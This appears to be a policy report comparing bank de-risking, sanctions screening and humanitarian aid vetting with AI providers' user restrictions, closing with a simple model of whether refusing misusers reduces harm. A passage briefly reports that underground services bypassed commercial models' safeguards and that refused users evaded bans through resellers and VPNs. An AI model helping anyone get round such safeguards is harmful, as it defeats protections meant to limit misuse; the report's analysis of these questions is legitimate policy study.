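Sanctions are a separate set of rules, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). When OFAC blocks a person, American banks must freeze that person's property and stop dealing with them. A bank that processes a payment for a blocked person can be fined even if it didn't know who the person was, although OFAC considers how careful the bank was when it sets the penalty.

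The block extends to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is on no list. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014) contains the current version of this 50 percent rule. The Commerce Department copied the test for its Affiliates Rule, but Anthropic's majority test requires more than 50 percent ownership.

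The sanctions rule counts stakes that are too small to trigger the rule on identifying owners. Suppose three blocked people each own 20 percent of a company. Together they own 60 percent, so the company is blocked. But none of them owns 25 percent, so the bank has no general duty to learn their names, unless one of them also runs the company. A cautious bank will therefore ask for more than the identification rule requires, or avoid companies with complicated ownership.

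OFAC has also made the threshold less dependable. The law firm Davis Polk cites newer guidance on sham transactions and several enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a US trust. OFAC treated the trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even though that person owned less than half. This makes it harder to avoid sanctions by keeping a stake at 49 percent, but banks can't rely on ownership percentages alone.

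### Why a bank drops an innocent customer

A bank's expected profit from a customer is roughly the fees it earns, minus the cost of checks, minus the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. The table applies this to three invented customers, assuming a fine of $50 million.

| Customer | Yearly fees | Yearly cost of checks | Yearly chance of a fine | Expected fine | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
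| Bakery | $600 | $50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 | $500 |
| Small money-transfer firm | $6,000 | $4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
| Large money-transfer firm | $200,000 | $40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |

The bank drops the small money-transfer firm, even though the firm has only a 0.01 percent chance of causing a fine that year, and keeps the large one, which is ten times as likely to cause one. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*, a commentary from a humanitarian group, criticizes the same pattern, in which a small firm with impeccable records may struggle to find a bank while banks may compete for the business of large-scale criminals.

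Better checks may not be enough for the small firm to keep its account. If the bank spent another $2,000 a year and halved the chance of a fine, the extra checks would save it $500 overall, but it would still lose $2,500 on the customer. It could instead raise its fees above $9,000. Some banks charge for compliance, and firms told GAO that they paid between $100 and several thousand dollars a month. Some firms found that bank charges had risen so much that it was cheaper to hire a courier to carry the cash.

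Every other bank can do the same calculation and reach the same answer. A firm may then have no bank at all, even though each refusal was reasonable for the bank that made it. The calculation doesn't include the effect on families who depend on the firm's transfers.

### How common de-risking is

For *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), the World Bank surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller banks about correspondent banking, in which a bank makes payments on behalf of a bank in another country. About half of the authorities and 75 percent of the large international banks reported a decline. The South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking* puts the share of large banks at two-thirds, with cuts of between 5 and 50 percent from 2012 to 2015. Because the survey included only 20 large banks, the two figures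 differ by about two banks.

The decline affected poor regions more. In a later survey by IFC (2017), the World Bank's private-sector arm, 27 percent of banks worldwide had lost correspondent relationships, compared with 35 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa.

The other 2015 survey is more useful here because it asked money-transfer firms what they did after losing their accounts. The World Bank reports that 28 percent of the firms could no longer use banking services. Three-quarters of those, or about 21 of every 100 firms that answered, stayed in business by settling their international transfers through other channels. The World Bank describes the other seven only as unable to operate regularly through banks, so some of them may have stopped operating. Firms that had already closed presumably didn't answer, which would make switching channels look more common relative to closing than it was.

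The Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023. Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023) reports that small and medium-sized money-service businesses were among the customers most often affected, and that the strategy names profitability as the main cause. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* says the strategy plays down the government's part in driving banks to drop customers.

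The cost of checks and the expected fine both reduce a bank's profit, so profit and regulation are not really rival explanations for dropping customers. Just Security reads the strategy as accepting this, at least in part. It also says that bank examiners can get into trouble if a bank handles criminal money, but not if it drops honest customers.

Charities are affected too. Just Security reports that 62.5 percent of nonprofit organisations faced obstacles to using financial services in 2020, including some carrying out US government programmes. That figure includes problems much milder than a closed account, and delayed international transfers are more common than closures. A delay may still do serious damage if the money is meant to buy food in an emergency.

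### Remittances to Somalia

Somalia is the best-known case. GAO's report cites Oxfam estimates that Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion in 2015, including $215 million from the United States. That was about as much as the country received in official aid. Most of this money goes through small specialised firms, because Somalia has few banks with foreign connections.

Several banks stopped serving these firms between 2011 and 2015. Sunrise Community Banks in Minnesota, home to many Somali Americans, stopped at the end of 2011. Barclays gave notice to many money-transfer firms in Britain in 2013, and Merchants Bank of California closed its Somali accounts in February 2015. GAO interviewed four firms that sent money from the United States to Somalia. All four had lost bank accounts, and two had lost all their corporate accounts.

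The firms told GAO that couriers now fly their cash to the United Arab Emirates, where a clearing house can pass the money on to Somalia. The sender in Minneapolis hands over dollars at a shop, and a relative in Mogadishu collects the money from the firm's local agent, much as before. Global Initiative's *Stricter measures targeting remittance companies* notes that this route came under particular strain during the coronavirus pandemic, when flights to the Gulf stopped.

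Whether the total amount sent fell is less clear. Treasury officials told GAO that they knew of no fall in remittances to any of the four fragile countries in its study, and pointed to World Bank estimates showing growth. But the World Bank published no remittance estimates for Somalia, the country with the worst banking problems, so the evidence there is mostly that the officials hadn't heard of a decline.

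Most of the 12 firms in GAO's study, which also covered Haiti, Liberia and Nepal, said prices for senders had risen only slightly or not at all. Some said they had made up for the extra cost by saving elsewhere or accepting lower profits. One firm serving Haiti used to pay about $15,000 a month to move money from its agents to its main bank account, and paid about $90,000 once it needed couriers and armoured trucks. Senders were generally satisfied, but GAO spoke to only six small groups, all of them people who still sent money. Some Somali senders disliked having to pay in cash and worried about carrying it.

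The Treasury can't measure how much money moved from banks to couriers. Anyone who takes more than $10,000 in cash out of the country must declare it, but the form doesn't record whether the cash is remittances and may list the Emirates as the destination instead of Somalia. Banks don't report the transfers they make for money-transfer firms, so the Treasury has no earlier figure for comparison. GAO recommended that the Treasury assess whether the shift to couriers was making financial crime harder to monitor.

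### Whether the couriers are less accountable

The World Bank (2015) warned that turning customers away could make finance less transparent by pushing payments into unregulated channels. GAO agrees that cash is generally harder to follow than a bank transfer. In the Somali case, however, only part of the payment chain changed. The firms are still subject to the Bank Secrecy Act and must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, a lower threshold than for banks. They also have a reason to declare their cash at the border, because they would need the paperwork for an insurance claim if somebody stole it.

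Senders told GAO that the firms' agents in Somalia know the local communities and have earned their trust, so an agent may recognise a recipient whom an American bank could not identify. But this knowledge helps an investigator only if the agent is willing to share it. Treasury officials said that some Somali firms had moved money for al-Shabaab, a terrorist organisation, so the banks' fears had some basis.

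GAO's interviews provide little evidence about unlicensed brokers because it spoke to established firms. If some senders switched to unlicensed brokers with contacts in Mogadishu, they would have lost most of the accountability that the licensed firms kept.

### Garantex and its successor

A sanctioned exchange can also take its customers with it. OFAC sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange that operated mainly from Moscow, in April 2022, but it stayed in business for almost three more years. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domains, and Tether, which issues a widely used cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, froze about $28 million held there.

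A new exchange called Grinex soon appeared. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2025, saying that Garantex employees had created it and that Garantex had moved its customers' deposits there. Customers could recover frozen balances as a token tied to the rouble. The Treasury said Grinex had already handled billions of dollars in transactions. That total includes new customers' transactions and money that changed hands several times, so it doesn't show what share of Garantex's business survived.

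The operator built these users an alternative, so they didn't need to look for one. Investigators could follow the move because transfers on most cryptocurrency networks are public, which makes them much easier to trace than cash. But investigators can see a payment without being able to stop it, and a Russian exchange that exists to avoid sanctions is unlikely to comply with an American subpoena.

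### What the checks achieve

The best evidence that checks do more than move dirty money around comes from Colombia, which tightened its banks' controls in 2008. *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, found that bank deposits then fell in places with a lot of drug trafficking. The traffickers may have kept the cash or laundered it another way, so this doesn't prove that they earned or spent less. The study also found that the lost deposits reduced lending elsewhere, which hurt small businesses that had nothing to do with drugs.

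Checks can also make crime more expensive without stopping it. If an honest firm's cost of moving money rises sixfold when it has to use trucks and couriers, a launderer who can't use a bank faces similar costs, plus the risk that the police will seize the cash. Garantex's operators lost their web domains, and its customers lost access to $28 million. These costs deter some crime, but they also fall on honest people who lose their banks and who may be less able to afford them.

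### Remedies

Regulators have mostly responded with guidance. In 2005, FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks to assess money-service businesses case by case, and several agencies repeated this advice over the next decade. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that some firms apparently lost their accounts after the 2005 guidance, contrary to the agencies' intent. About half of the banks GAO interviewed found the later guidance helpful. Others still didn't know how much checking was enough, and the Treasury was reluctant to give very specific examples because it didn't want banks to treat compliance as a checklist.

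OFAC can remove the legal obstacle to a type of payment, such as one for humanitarian work, by issuing a general licence that permits it despite the sanctions. Just Security expects these licences to help charities make their case to banks but not to guarantee them an account, because a lawful payment can still be unprofitable to check.

Some banks and money-transfer firms asked for a safe harbour, which would protect a bank from punishment if it carried out an agreed set of checks and a customer still turned out to be a criminal. The Treasury objected that criminals might exploit such an exemption, but in April 2026 it proposed a weaker protection. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that if a bank has set up a proper programme, FinCEN generally wouldn't take enforcement action unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. According to the accounting firm BDO, the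 comment period closed on 9 June, and the rule was still a proposal in late summer.

If the proposed rule cut the bank's yearly chance of a fine over the small money-transfer firm in the table from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, the expected fine would fall to $1,000, and the bank would earn $1,000 from the firm instead of losing $3,000. But the rule wouldn't change liability under sanctions, which is a large part of the risk in places such as Somalia.

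The government could also transfer the money itself. A later GAO report describes a proposal for an American agency in a high-risk country to receive emergency humanitarian funds and pass them on. Treasury staff worried that this would give the country's government less reason to fix its financial system. They may be right in general, but families who need money for food can't wait for Somalia to reform its central bank.

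A government can also require banks to accept people. Since 2016, European Union law has given legal residents a right to a basic account, although a bank must still refuse if opening one would break money-laundering rules. The right covers only consumers, so it wouldn't help a money-transfer company. The US Treasury says it cannot order banks to open accounts. But Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) lists "debanking" as a focus of American enforcement in the first half of the year, so refusing a customer may be starting to carry legal risk too.

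A rule that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 could also lead to more refusals. It states explicitly that banks may ask about the immigration and employment status of a company's owners. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that banks would not have to ask in every case, but may not know how to react to the answers. A bank that is unsure may find it easiest to drop the customer.

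There is no good before-and-after study of any of these remedies. GAO found that the agencies had done little to assess their guidance beyond talking to banks and reading examination results. Just Security reported that the Somali-American firms still relied mainly on couriers as of 2023.

### What carries over to AI providers

AI developers face much the same economics with small customers as banks do. If Lena, the website tester, pays a developer $20 a month, a $300 manual review of her work would use up 15 months of her fees. Reviewing a bank with thousands of users costs more, but the developer earns the money back quickly. Without cheap automated checks, a developer that must vet everyone who does security work has a commercial reason to vet only large organisations.

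Fines are much less of a threat to AI developers than to banks, at least for now, because no general rule punishes developers whenever a customer turns out to be a criminal. If legislators introduced liability regardless of fault, Lena's profession or country could become enough reason to drop her. The November chip rule already puts data centres in a position closer to that of banks. It is stricter in one respect, because data centres have to ask about their customers' customers, which the Treasury says it doesn't expect of banks.

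AI developers also have more options than banks do. A bank handling a bulk transfer for a money-transfer firm may not see who is sending each payment or why. A developer that hosts its own model can read each request, and can refuse it or answer it with a weaker model without dropping the customer. It therefore has less excuse for dropping whole classes of people, unless it has promised not to read their requests.

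Customers dropped by a bank and users refused by an AI provider also have quite different alternatives. A Somali firm that loses its bank still needs couriers, a clearing house and an agent to pay out the money, and an investigator can question any of them. Moving cash also gets more expensive with the amount and the distance. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no partner at the other end and files no form at the border, and each further request costs little more than the electricity.

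## Vetting the recipients of aid

Banks drop honest customers mainly because checking them costs too much. Governments that fund humanitarian aid worry instead that an aid organization's employee, supplier or local partner belongs to an armed group and will pass it money or food. American law makes it a crime to give material support to terrorists, so the US government checks, or "vets", many of the people who handle its aid. Vetting resembles a bank's customer check, except that the government searches the records itself, including secret ones.

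### The Partner Vetting System

Until 2025 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) managed most American aid. It used its Partner Vetting System in Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon, Pakistan, Syria, Yemen, and the West Bank and Gaza. *West Bank and Gaza* (2026), an audit by USAID's Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes how the system worked there.

1. An organisation filled in a form about itself and its "key individuals", such as its directors, the programme manager and anyone else with significant responsibility for the money.
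2. USAID analysts at the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center searched public and nonpublic databases for links to terrorism.
3. If they found something damaging, a working group at USAID discussed it and decided. If they found nothing and the money was a grant, the State Department did a second review.
4. USAID told the aid group that had asked for the check whether the organisation was eligible.

The State Department has a similar form. Its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*, filed in 2026, lists the details the department requests about each key person, including date and place of birth, citizenship, identity numbers, home address, employer and, as a new requirement, a copy of a photo identity card.

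Vetting reached only part of the way down the chain of payments. Suppose a Danish charity wins a USAID grant to supply clean water in Gaza and pays several others to help. The table applies USAID's 2007 rules for the West Bank and Gaza to this example.

| Who receives the money or goods | Vetted? |
|---|---|
| The Danish charity | Yes, but only its key individuals |
| A Palestinian organisation with a $200,000 subgrant | Yes |
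| A neighbourhood association that the Palestinian organisation pays | No, because it is on the third tier |
| A trucking firm with a $20,000 contract | No, if it gets less than $25,000 in 12 months |
| A family that receives $300 worth of water and soap | No, because the value is under the $5,000 limit for a household |

If a UN agency won the grant instead, USAID would vet none of that agency's own staff. USAID personnel told the auditors they didn't know why USAID had set the thresholds at these levels, and nobody had changed them since 2007.

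USAID could refuse a recipient without proof of a crime, because its definition of a prohibited party included anyone it had "reasonable grounds to suspect" of supporting terrorism, now or in the past (USAID, 2022). An organisation could ask USAID to reconsider. Under its regulation, the agency had seven days to decide whether new information justified a different result, and that decision was final. Organisations also couldn't appeal the decision to require vetting, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

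The State Department allows a similar request but generally doesn't reveal the damaging information, because much of it is sensitive. An applicant has to rebut an accusation without knowing what it is, like someone who fails OpenAI's identity check. The State Department has a stronger reason for secrecy than OpenAI does, since an explanation might expose an informant. But secrecy makes errors hard to correct, especially when two people share a name.

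### Refusals, errors and delays

Under the four awards that USAID OIG examined, worth $478 million, USAID cleared 622 of 627 people and organisations between January 2023 and October 2024. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, had submitted the five that were refused. USAID gave no reasons in its notices and encouraged the WFP to find other candidates.

The State Department refused somewhat more in a joint pilot with USAID from 2012 to 2017. Its *Acquisition Regulation and Grants Regulation* (2024) reports that 4.6 percent of applicants had key people with damaging information on record and the department ruled out 2.98 percent of applicants. The department therefore cleared about a third of those flagged.

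A low refusal rate could mean that few applicants had terrorist links, that those who did stayed away, or that the search missed them. These figures also don't measure how many refusals were mistaken. The auditors did identify people whom USAID never vetted. In the same four awards, implementers estimated that these included about 200 local UN staff, more than 160 employees of other aid groups and 106 small subcontractors. Hundreds of thousands of people who received aid also went unvetted.

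If checks were extended to everyone who receives food, even a low error rate would affect many people. In a programme with 774,000 recipients, like the largest in the sample, wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of them would deny or delay food for 774 people. Common names and spelling variations would make such errors likely. Even the vetting records for a few hundred names contained duplicates and several versions of the same name.

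USAID also relied on aid groups to report whom it should vet and didn't check independently that they had named everyone. In August 2025, 30 of the vetting system's 36 automatic reports didn't work. GAO found that for fiscal years 2015 to 2019, USAID had vetted the direct recipients of one type of funding for the West Bank and Gaza as required, but didn't consistently vet the organisations those recipients paid. GAO later reported that two of eight compliance reviews had found problems, including missing or late vetting. SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, reported that USAID's humanitarian bureau didn't comply with its own vetting procedures in Afghanistan from July 2021 to July 2022.

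The State Department says its vetting takes under 14 days on average and runs alongside the rest of the selection process. A five-year school programme can tolerate a two-week wait, but that is a long time for people without food. Some cases may also take much longer than the average. An aid group that replaces a manager must submit the new name too, and under USAID's rules it had 15 days to do so.

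### After USAID closed

The government halted foreign aid in January 2025 and put many USAID staff on leave in February, including the staff of the humanitarian bureau's vetting unit. The inspector general warned that this had undermined both vetting and the outside monitors who check deliveries, according to Devex, a news site about aid. The State Department took over USAID's remaining awards by July.

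The State Department already had a vetting office, which had been checking applicants since 2012. That office searches commercial, public and classified records and passes any damaging information to the office running the programme, which decides whether to proceed and may do so despite the information. Organisations that receive money must resubmit their key people for vetting every year. The department expects to receive 7,000 forms a year, which would cost it $2.4 million, or about $340 per form.

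State's vetting programme doesn't cover contributions to UN agencies, so the change of department didn't close that gap. State Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Population, Refugees, and Migration’s Efforts To Mitigate* (2026) reviewed six contributions worth $382 million to three UN agencies. The bureau had relied on the agencies' own safeguards without independently checking that they worked, and some officials didn't know they could apply certain safeguards to the agencies' local partners.

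USAID OIG (2025) urged the State Department to adopt award conditions as strong as USAID's, including a certificate about past dealings with terrorist organisations and a duty to report fraud. State Department OIG (2026) found that by July 2026 the department had not fully carried out earlier recommendations on whether it had enough staff for its reorganised work.

### Somalia and the 2011 famine

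The UN declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia in July 2011. Aid had already faced two barriers there for more than a year. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south and had forced out many aid organisations. The United States had listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation in 2008, so an aid group that paid the militants' road tolls or registration fees risked breaking American law.

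The American restrictions mostly affected funding. US humanitarian funding for Somalia fell steeply between 2008 and 2010, partly because officials feared that food was reaching al-Shabaab. They had some reason to worry, as UN investigators estimated in March 2010 that up to half of the food aid was going to contractors, militants and local UN workers. The WFP disputed this estimate.

Al-Shabaab restricted which aid organisations could work in the area. In January 2010 the WFP suspended operations in much of the south after militants demanded payments and told it to stop employing women. Al-Shabaab then banned the WFP. In November 2011, during the famine, it banned 16 other aid organisations.

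The events of August 2011 help to separate the two effects. The United States relaxed its rules and assured aid groups that it would not prosecute them for incidental payments made in good faith. The WFP still couldn't return to the areas where al-Shabaab had banned it, so by then the ban restricted the largest food supplier more than the US rules did. But al-Shabaab let some organisations keep working in the south, including Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that takes no US government money. The US restrictions may have been decisive for groups that al-Shabaab would have let in but that depended on American funds, above all in 2009 and 2010, when there was still time to prepare.

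Researchers later put the deaths at about 260,000, but that total can't be divided between the two causes. Drought and high food prices also contributed. Many organisations faced both barriers, so removing only one would have achieved little.

### Israel's registration rules

In December 2024 the Israeli government approved Resolution 2542, under which international groups that help Palestinians must register again with a ministry. The groups must submit lists of their staff, including Palestinian employees. Human Rights Watch's *Israel* (2026) reports that the government can refuse or cancel the registration of any group or employee it considers a security risk. Registration also leads to recommendations for foreign employees' visas and work permits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*.

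On 30 December 2025, Israel told 37 organisations, including MSF, Oxfam, CARE and the Norwegian Refugee Council, that their registrations had expired. They had 60 days to hand over the lists or stop work in Gaza and the West Bank. An umbrella body went to court, and in late February the High Court froze the ban while it considered the case. JNS's *High Court rejects challenge to Israel’s aid organization vetting system* (2026) gives government figures for March. Of about 130 organisations, Israel had approved 30, refused 19 and was still reviewing 47, while 34 had yet to begin.

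The Israeli government says that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad exploited aid organisations under the old system, and that the new one protects aid without limiting it. Israel's strongest argument is that it can know things about a job applicant that an aid group can't. An ordinary background check could easily miss a fighter who is on no public list. In 2024, MSF confirmed that a man whom Israel described as an Islamic Jihad rocket specialist was on its staff, but denied that he was a terrorist. According to JNS, the Israeli army then released photographs of him in Islamic Jihad uniform.

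The organisations object to giving their employees' names to one side in a war. MSF has lost 15 employees in Gaza since the war began and fears for the safety of the rest, according to The Standard's *Israel Supreme Court lifts ban on Gaza foreign aid organisations* (2026). Oxfam says handing over the data would breach its duty of care to staff, data protection law and the humanitarian principles that keep aid neutral. The organisations also worry that other governments will copy the rule.

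Some of the conditions have little to do with terrorism. Arnaout (2026) writes in *Israel's High Court gives aid groups 30 days to submit employee lists* that groups also oppose requirements to identify the people they help and to refrain from criticising Israel. Israel's case for running a security check on a driver doesn't justify limiting what Oxfam may say in public.

In May 2026 the High Court rejected the petition and gave the groups 30 days to comply. Israel National News' *Supreme Court upholds NGO security screening framework* quotes the court calling the demand for staff information "a limited and proportionate measure". The judges added that a group's assessment of its own staff can't replace the state's. In February the court had found a real legal dispute about employees' privacy under European law.

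The groups accept some staff checks. *Continuing Oversight of U.S.-Funded Aid Programming in Gaza* (Bottary, 2026), a memo from a senior USAID investigator that a news site published, describes how six of them screen people. The French group ACTED checks its staff and suppliers against more than 2,000 sanctions and compliance lists every 24 hours. Action Against Hunger searches applicants' social media for mentions of 7 October, the date of the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. All six gave what Bottary calls complete responses to a request for information that included the names and national identity numbers of employees on American awards.

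The dispute is largely about who receives the list and what they might do with it. Bottary also reports that in January 2025 two men with identification from Hamas's interior ministry tried to get employee data from the medical charity Project Hope, whose staff told them they weren't authorised to share it. As a possible compromise, a neutral body could compare the names with Israel's records and report only the matches. Israel would have to trust that body with its intelligence, and the groups would have to accept that a match reveals an employee's name.

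### Who delivered aid instead

MSF's 28 foreign staff left Gaza at the end of February 2026. Its 1,200 Palestinian employees kept treating patients, but their stocks were dwindling because Israel had let in none of MSF's supplies since the end of 2025. The departure left local staff facing more of the remaining danger.

Human Rights Watch wrote in February that Israel had not committed to filling the gap the barred groups would leave. Before the court froze the ban, the UN's humanitarian office forecast that if the barred groups stopped work, one in three health facilities in Gaza would close and 20,000 patients would lose specialised monthly care. Groups with approved registrations could take over some of the work, but those that distribute blankets can't easily replace surgical teams.

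American funding is a clearer example of replacement. In January 2024 the United States paused its funding for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, because Israel alleged that some of the agency's employees had taken part in the October 2023 attack. That August, a UN investigation reported that nine of them may have. The United States gave money to other UN bodies instead, including $115.4 million to the International Organization for Migration and $125 million to UNICEF, the UN children's fund. These are established organisations with offices, accounts and published rules, but the State Department's Office of Inspector General found the safeguards on those awards inadequate too, so the switch may not have made the money much safer.

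The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private substitute supported by Israel and the United States, began operating in May 2025, while the registration dispute was still developing. It handed out food at a few sites guarded by American contractors. The UN refused to take part, and its human rights office reported that hundreds of people were killed near the sites, a figure the foundation disputed. The foundation closed in November 2025, before the 37 groups received their notices, so it did not replace them. Its supporters wanted to keep food from Hamas, but the operation they backed had less experience of relief work and fewer outside observers than the UN's.

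### Risk passed to subcontractors

Vetting may also encourage aid groups to rely on subcontractors further down the chain. USAID's rules would allow the Danish charity in the earlier example to avoid delays by splitting a $40,000 trucking job between two firms, neither of which USAID would vet. The 106 unvetted subcontractors in the audit aren't evidence that anybody did this, because most small jobs are small for ordinary reasons.

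War is at least as important a cause of weak supervision. Love-Grayer, a director at GAO, testified in *Foreign Assistance* (2026) that USAID often couldn't visit projects in conflict areas of Ukraine, Nigeria and Somalia. Its partners said they couldn't safely reach some of their own sites either, so they would have depended on local subcontractors even without vetting. She also found that State and USAID had weak oversight of these lower-level recipients, so responsibility tends to move to the people the government oversees least.

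The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that vetting pushes aid toward less accountable channels. MSF's experience in Gaza is good evidence of withdrawal and of greater danger for local staff. There is much less evidence that unknown commercial firms replace vetted charities.

### How much aid is diverted

Supporters of vetting can point to real infiltration. By June 2026, American investigators had referred more than 100 current and former UNRWA staff to the State Department over alleged links to Hamas or the October attack. The department can bar people from US-funded work, and in February it barred a school principal after investigators found evidence that he was also a Hamas operative (USAID OIG, 2026). The Partner Vetting System would not have checked people like him, because USAID's rules exempted UN staff.

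A referral is an accusation, and an employee's membership of Hamas doesn't show that he stole aid. Reuters reported in July 2025 that an internal USAID analysis of 156 thefts and losses of US-funded supplies in Gaza found no evidence of massive theft by Hamas. Nobody vetted the people who finally received the aid, which was an important limit on the analysis, and the State Department rejected its conclusion. USAID OIG was still investigating allegations of theft and interference in 2026.

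The six aid groups in Bottary's memo reported no interference by Hamas's military wing, but several described pressure from Hamas's civilian ministries. In March 2025, someone claiming to be from a ministry asked ACTED for its lists of beneficiaries, and later threatened that the police would stop the group's work. Aid groups have an incentive not to report theft that could cost them funding, so these reports may understate the problem.

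Somalia provides the clearest evidence of large-scale diversion, and vetting would have done little to prevent it there. A UN assessment in 2023 found that the diversion was widespread and systemic. People in displacement camps said that camp managers and others had forced them to give up a large part of the cash they received. Checking a charity's directors against a terrorist list wouldn't stop a camp manager from taking money from recipients after it is distributed. Visits, confidential complaint lines and direct payments to phones might help more, though a manager can still demand cash from someone paid by phone.

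### Exempting a purpose

Sanctions law can also exempt a type of activity, so that aid workers don't need to clear every official or supplier they pay. UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, does this for the UN's asset freezes. It permits payments, goods and services needed to deliver humanitarian aid or meet basic human needs. Organisations that use it must still make reasonable efforts to limit how much people under sanctions benefit.

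Suppose a charity delivering food has to pay a harbour fee to a port whose director is under UN sanctions. The exemption lets the charity pay because the payment is part of delivering the food. Otherwise, it would have to find another port or apply for permission while the food waited on the ship. The charity doesn't have to prove that the director is innocent, but it should keep records of what the payment was for.

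Later that month the US Treasury added matching general licences to many of its sanctions programmes. The licences cover the official work of the US government and certain international organisations, charities' relief projects, and sales of food and medicine. In Gaza they matter more than the resolution, because Hamas isn't on the UN's sanctions list.

The Somali case shows the limits of exemptions. The Security Council exempted aid from its Somalia sanctions in March 2010, but American law didn't change, and no resolution could make al-Shabaab admit the WFP. The 2022 measures also leave the criminal ban on material support in place, and they don't oblige banks to transfer charities' money.

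The Security Council initially applied the exemption to its sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda for two years. In December 2024 it extended the exemption without an end date, which suggests that member governments hadn't seen abuse serious enough to end it. The extension was a political judgement and doesn't measure how much more aid arrived or how much went astray. A proper evaluation would compare delays, refused payments and losses before and after the exemption in several countries.

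An AI developer could borrow part of this design by exempting certain purposes from a regional ban, such as repairing a hospital's software. But an AI user's stated purpose is much harder to check than a harbour fee paid to deliver food. The fee leaves a receipt, and an inspector may be able to visit the place where the food arrives.

### People with no other supplier

When USAID refused five of the WFP's candidates, the WFP could look for others. This kind of refusal does the least harm, because another firm can do the same trucking. Refusing a whole organisation does far more harm if it runs the only clinic in a district. Its patients lose their care, though they didn't apply to USAID and can't appeal the refusal.

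Refused AI users usually have an alternative. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, its staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines. But a kidney patient in Gaza whose clinic closes has no such substitute for dialysis.

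## When a stricter rule lowers harm

A rule can turn many people away and still do little to reduce misuse if they continue elsewhere. For each rule, the table shows how easily refused users can do so and what researchers know about what those users did.

| Rule | What it tests | Who is liable | Nearest substitute | What refused users did | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans by region and ownership at US developers | Location, ownership | Mostly nobody by law | DeepSeek, free and good enough for everyday use | Some researchers used resellers. Many people in Belarus, Cuba and Russia used DeepSeek. Some Russians may have given up | Fair, but no study followed users before and after a ban |
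| Identity checks for cyber models | Identity, stated purpose | Nobody by law, though members can lose access | Open-weight models some months behind | Unknown | Very weak |
| June 2026 order | Nationality | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 and rival models | Many probably went back to an older Claude model. The shutdown couldn't reveal evasion | Weak |
| November 2026 chip rule | Headquarters of the renter and its parent | Chip exporters and data centres | Chinese chips, weaker for training | Some looked for undeclared intermediaries | Very weak |
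| Italy's ChatGPT block | Location | OpenAI | GitHub Copilot, for programmers | Searches for VPNs jumped | Fair for attempted evasion, poor for the rest |
| US age checks | Age | The websites | Almost identical sites | 59 percent of time stayed, 21 percent moved and 21 percent stopped | Good, for adults |
| Bank checks | Identity, ownership, risk | The bank | Couriers, at a much higher cost | About three-quarters of money-transfer firms cut off from banks used other channels | Fair, but firms that closed couldn't answer |
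| Aid vetting | Links to armed groups | The aid group | Another supplier, or none | Some groups withdrew | Weak |

Only the American age-check study measured all three responses, and it covered people visiting pornography sites. None of these cases shows what would-be criminals did after an AI developer refused them. A mathematical model with invented numbers can at least show which facts would matter most.

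### A model of misuse after a refusal

Suppose a rule refuses a group of people who would have misused an AI model. A share *e* of them evade the rule, a share *s* switch to a substitute, and a share *d* drop out, so *e* + *s* + *d* = 1. Without the rule, each would have done an average harm of h0. Those who evade it do an average harm of hE, those who switch do hS, and those who drop out do none. The rule lowers the harm from misuse if

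*e* × hE + *s* × hS < h0

The inputs in the calculations below are illustrative. Suppose 20 percent of misusers evade the rule, 60 percent switch and 20 percent drop out, and that evaders do as much harm as before, so hE = h0 = 1. The rule then lowers harm if 0.2 + 0.6 × hS is less than 1. It raises harm only if hS exceeds about 1.33, meaning that switching makes the average misuser over a third more harmful.

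When evaders do the same harm as before, evasion makes the rule less effective but can't make it backfire. The limit on hS is then 1 + *d*/*s*, so it depends on how many people drop out for each one who switches. If criminals behaved like the visitors in the age-check study, who switched and dropped out in equal shares, the limit would be 2. If nobody dropped out, the limit would be 1, and the rule would backfire if the substitute made people even slightly more harmful.

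Evaders may do more or less harm than before. A reseller may give them a weaker model, which lowers hE, or a false name may delay a ban, which raises it. It can also be hard to tell evasion from substitution. Google reports that underground services such as Xanthorox claimed to have independent models but relied on commercial ones whose safeguards they had bypassed. A criminal who pays for such a service appears to have switched, but the original developer can still find and close the account behind it.

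### Research on displaced crime

Criminologists have long studied whether patrols, cameras and better locks prevent crime or only move it. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for such displacement, 38 found some. Another 33 looked for the opposite effect, in which crime also falls in places or at times that the measure didn't target, and 30 of them found it.

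CREST concludes that this wider benefit is more likely than displacement. The counts only weakly support that conclusion, because researchers who looked for a wider benefit may have had reason to expect one. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering medium-sized and large areas, also found that displacement was uncommon. CREST adds that a measure can succeed even if it displaces some crime, since the displaced crimes may be fewer or less serious than those prevented. Few of the studies compared the two, though the model requires that comparison.

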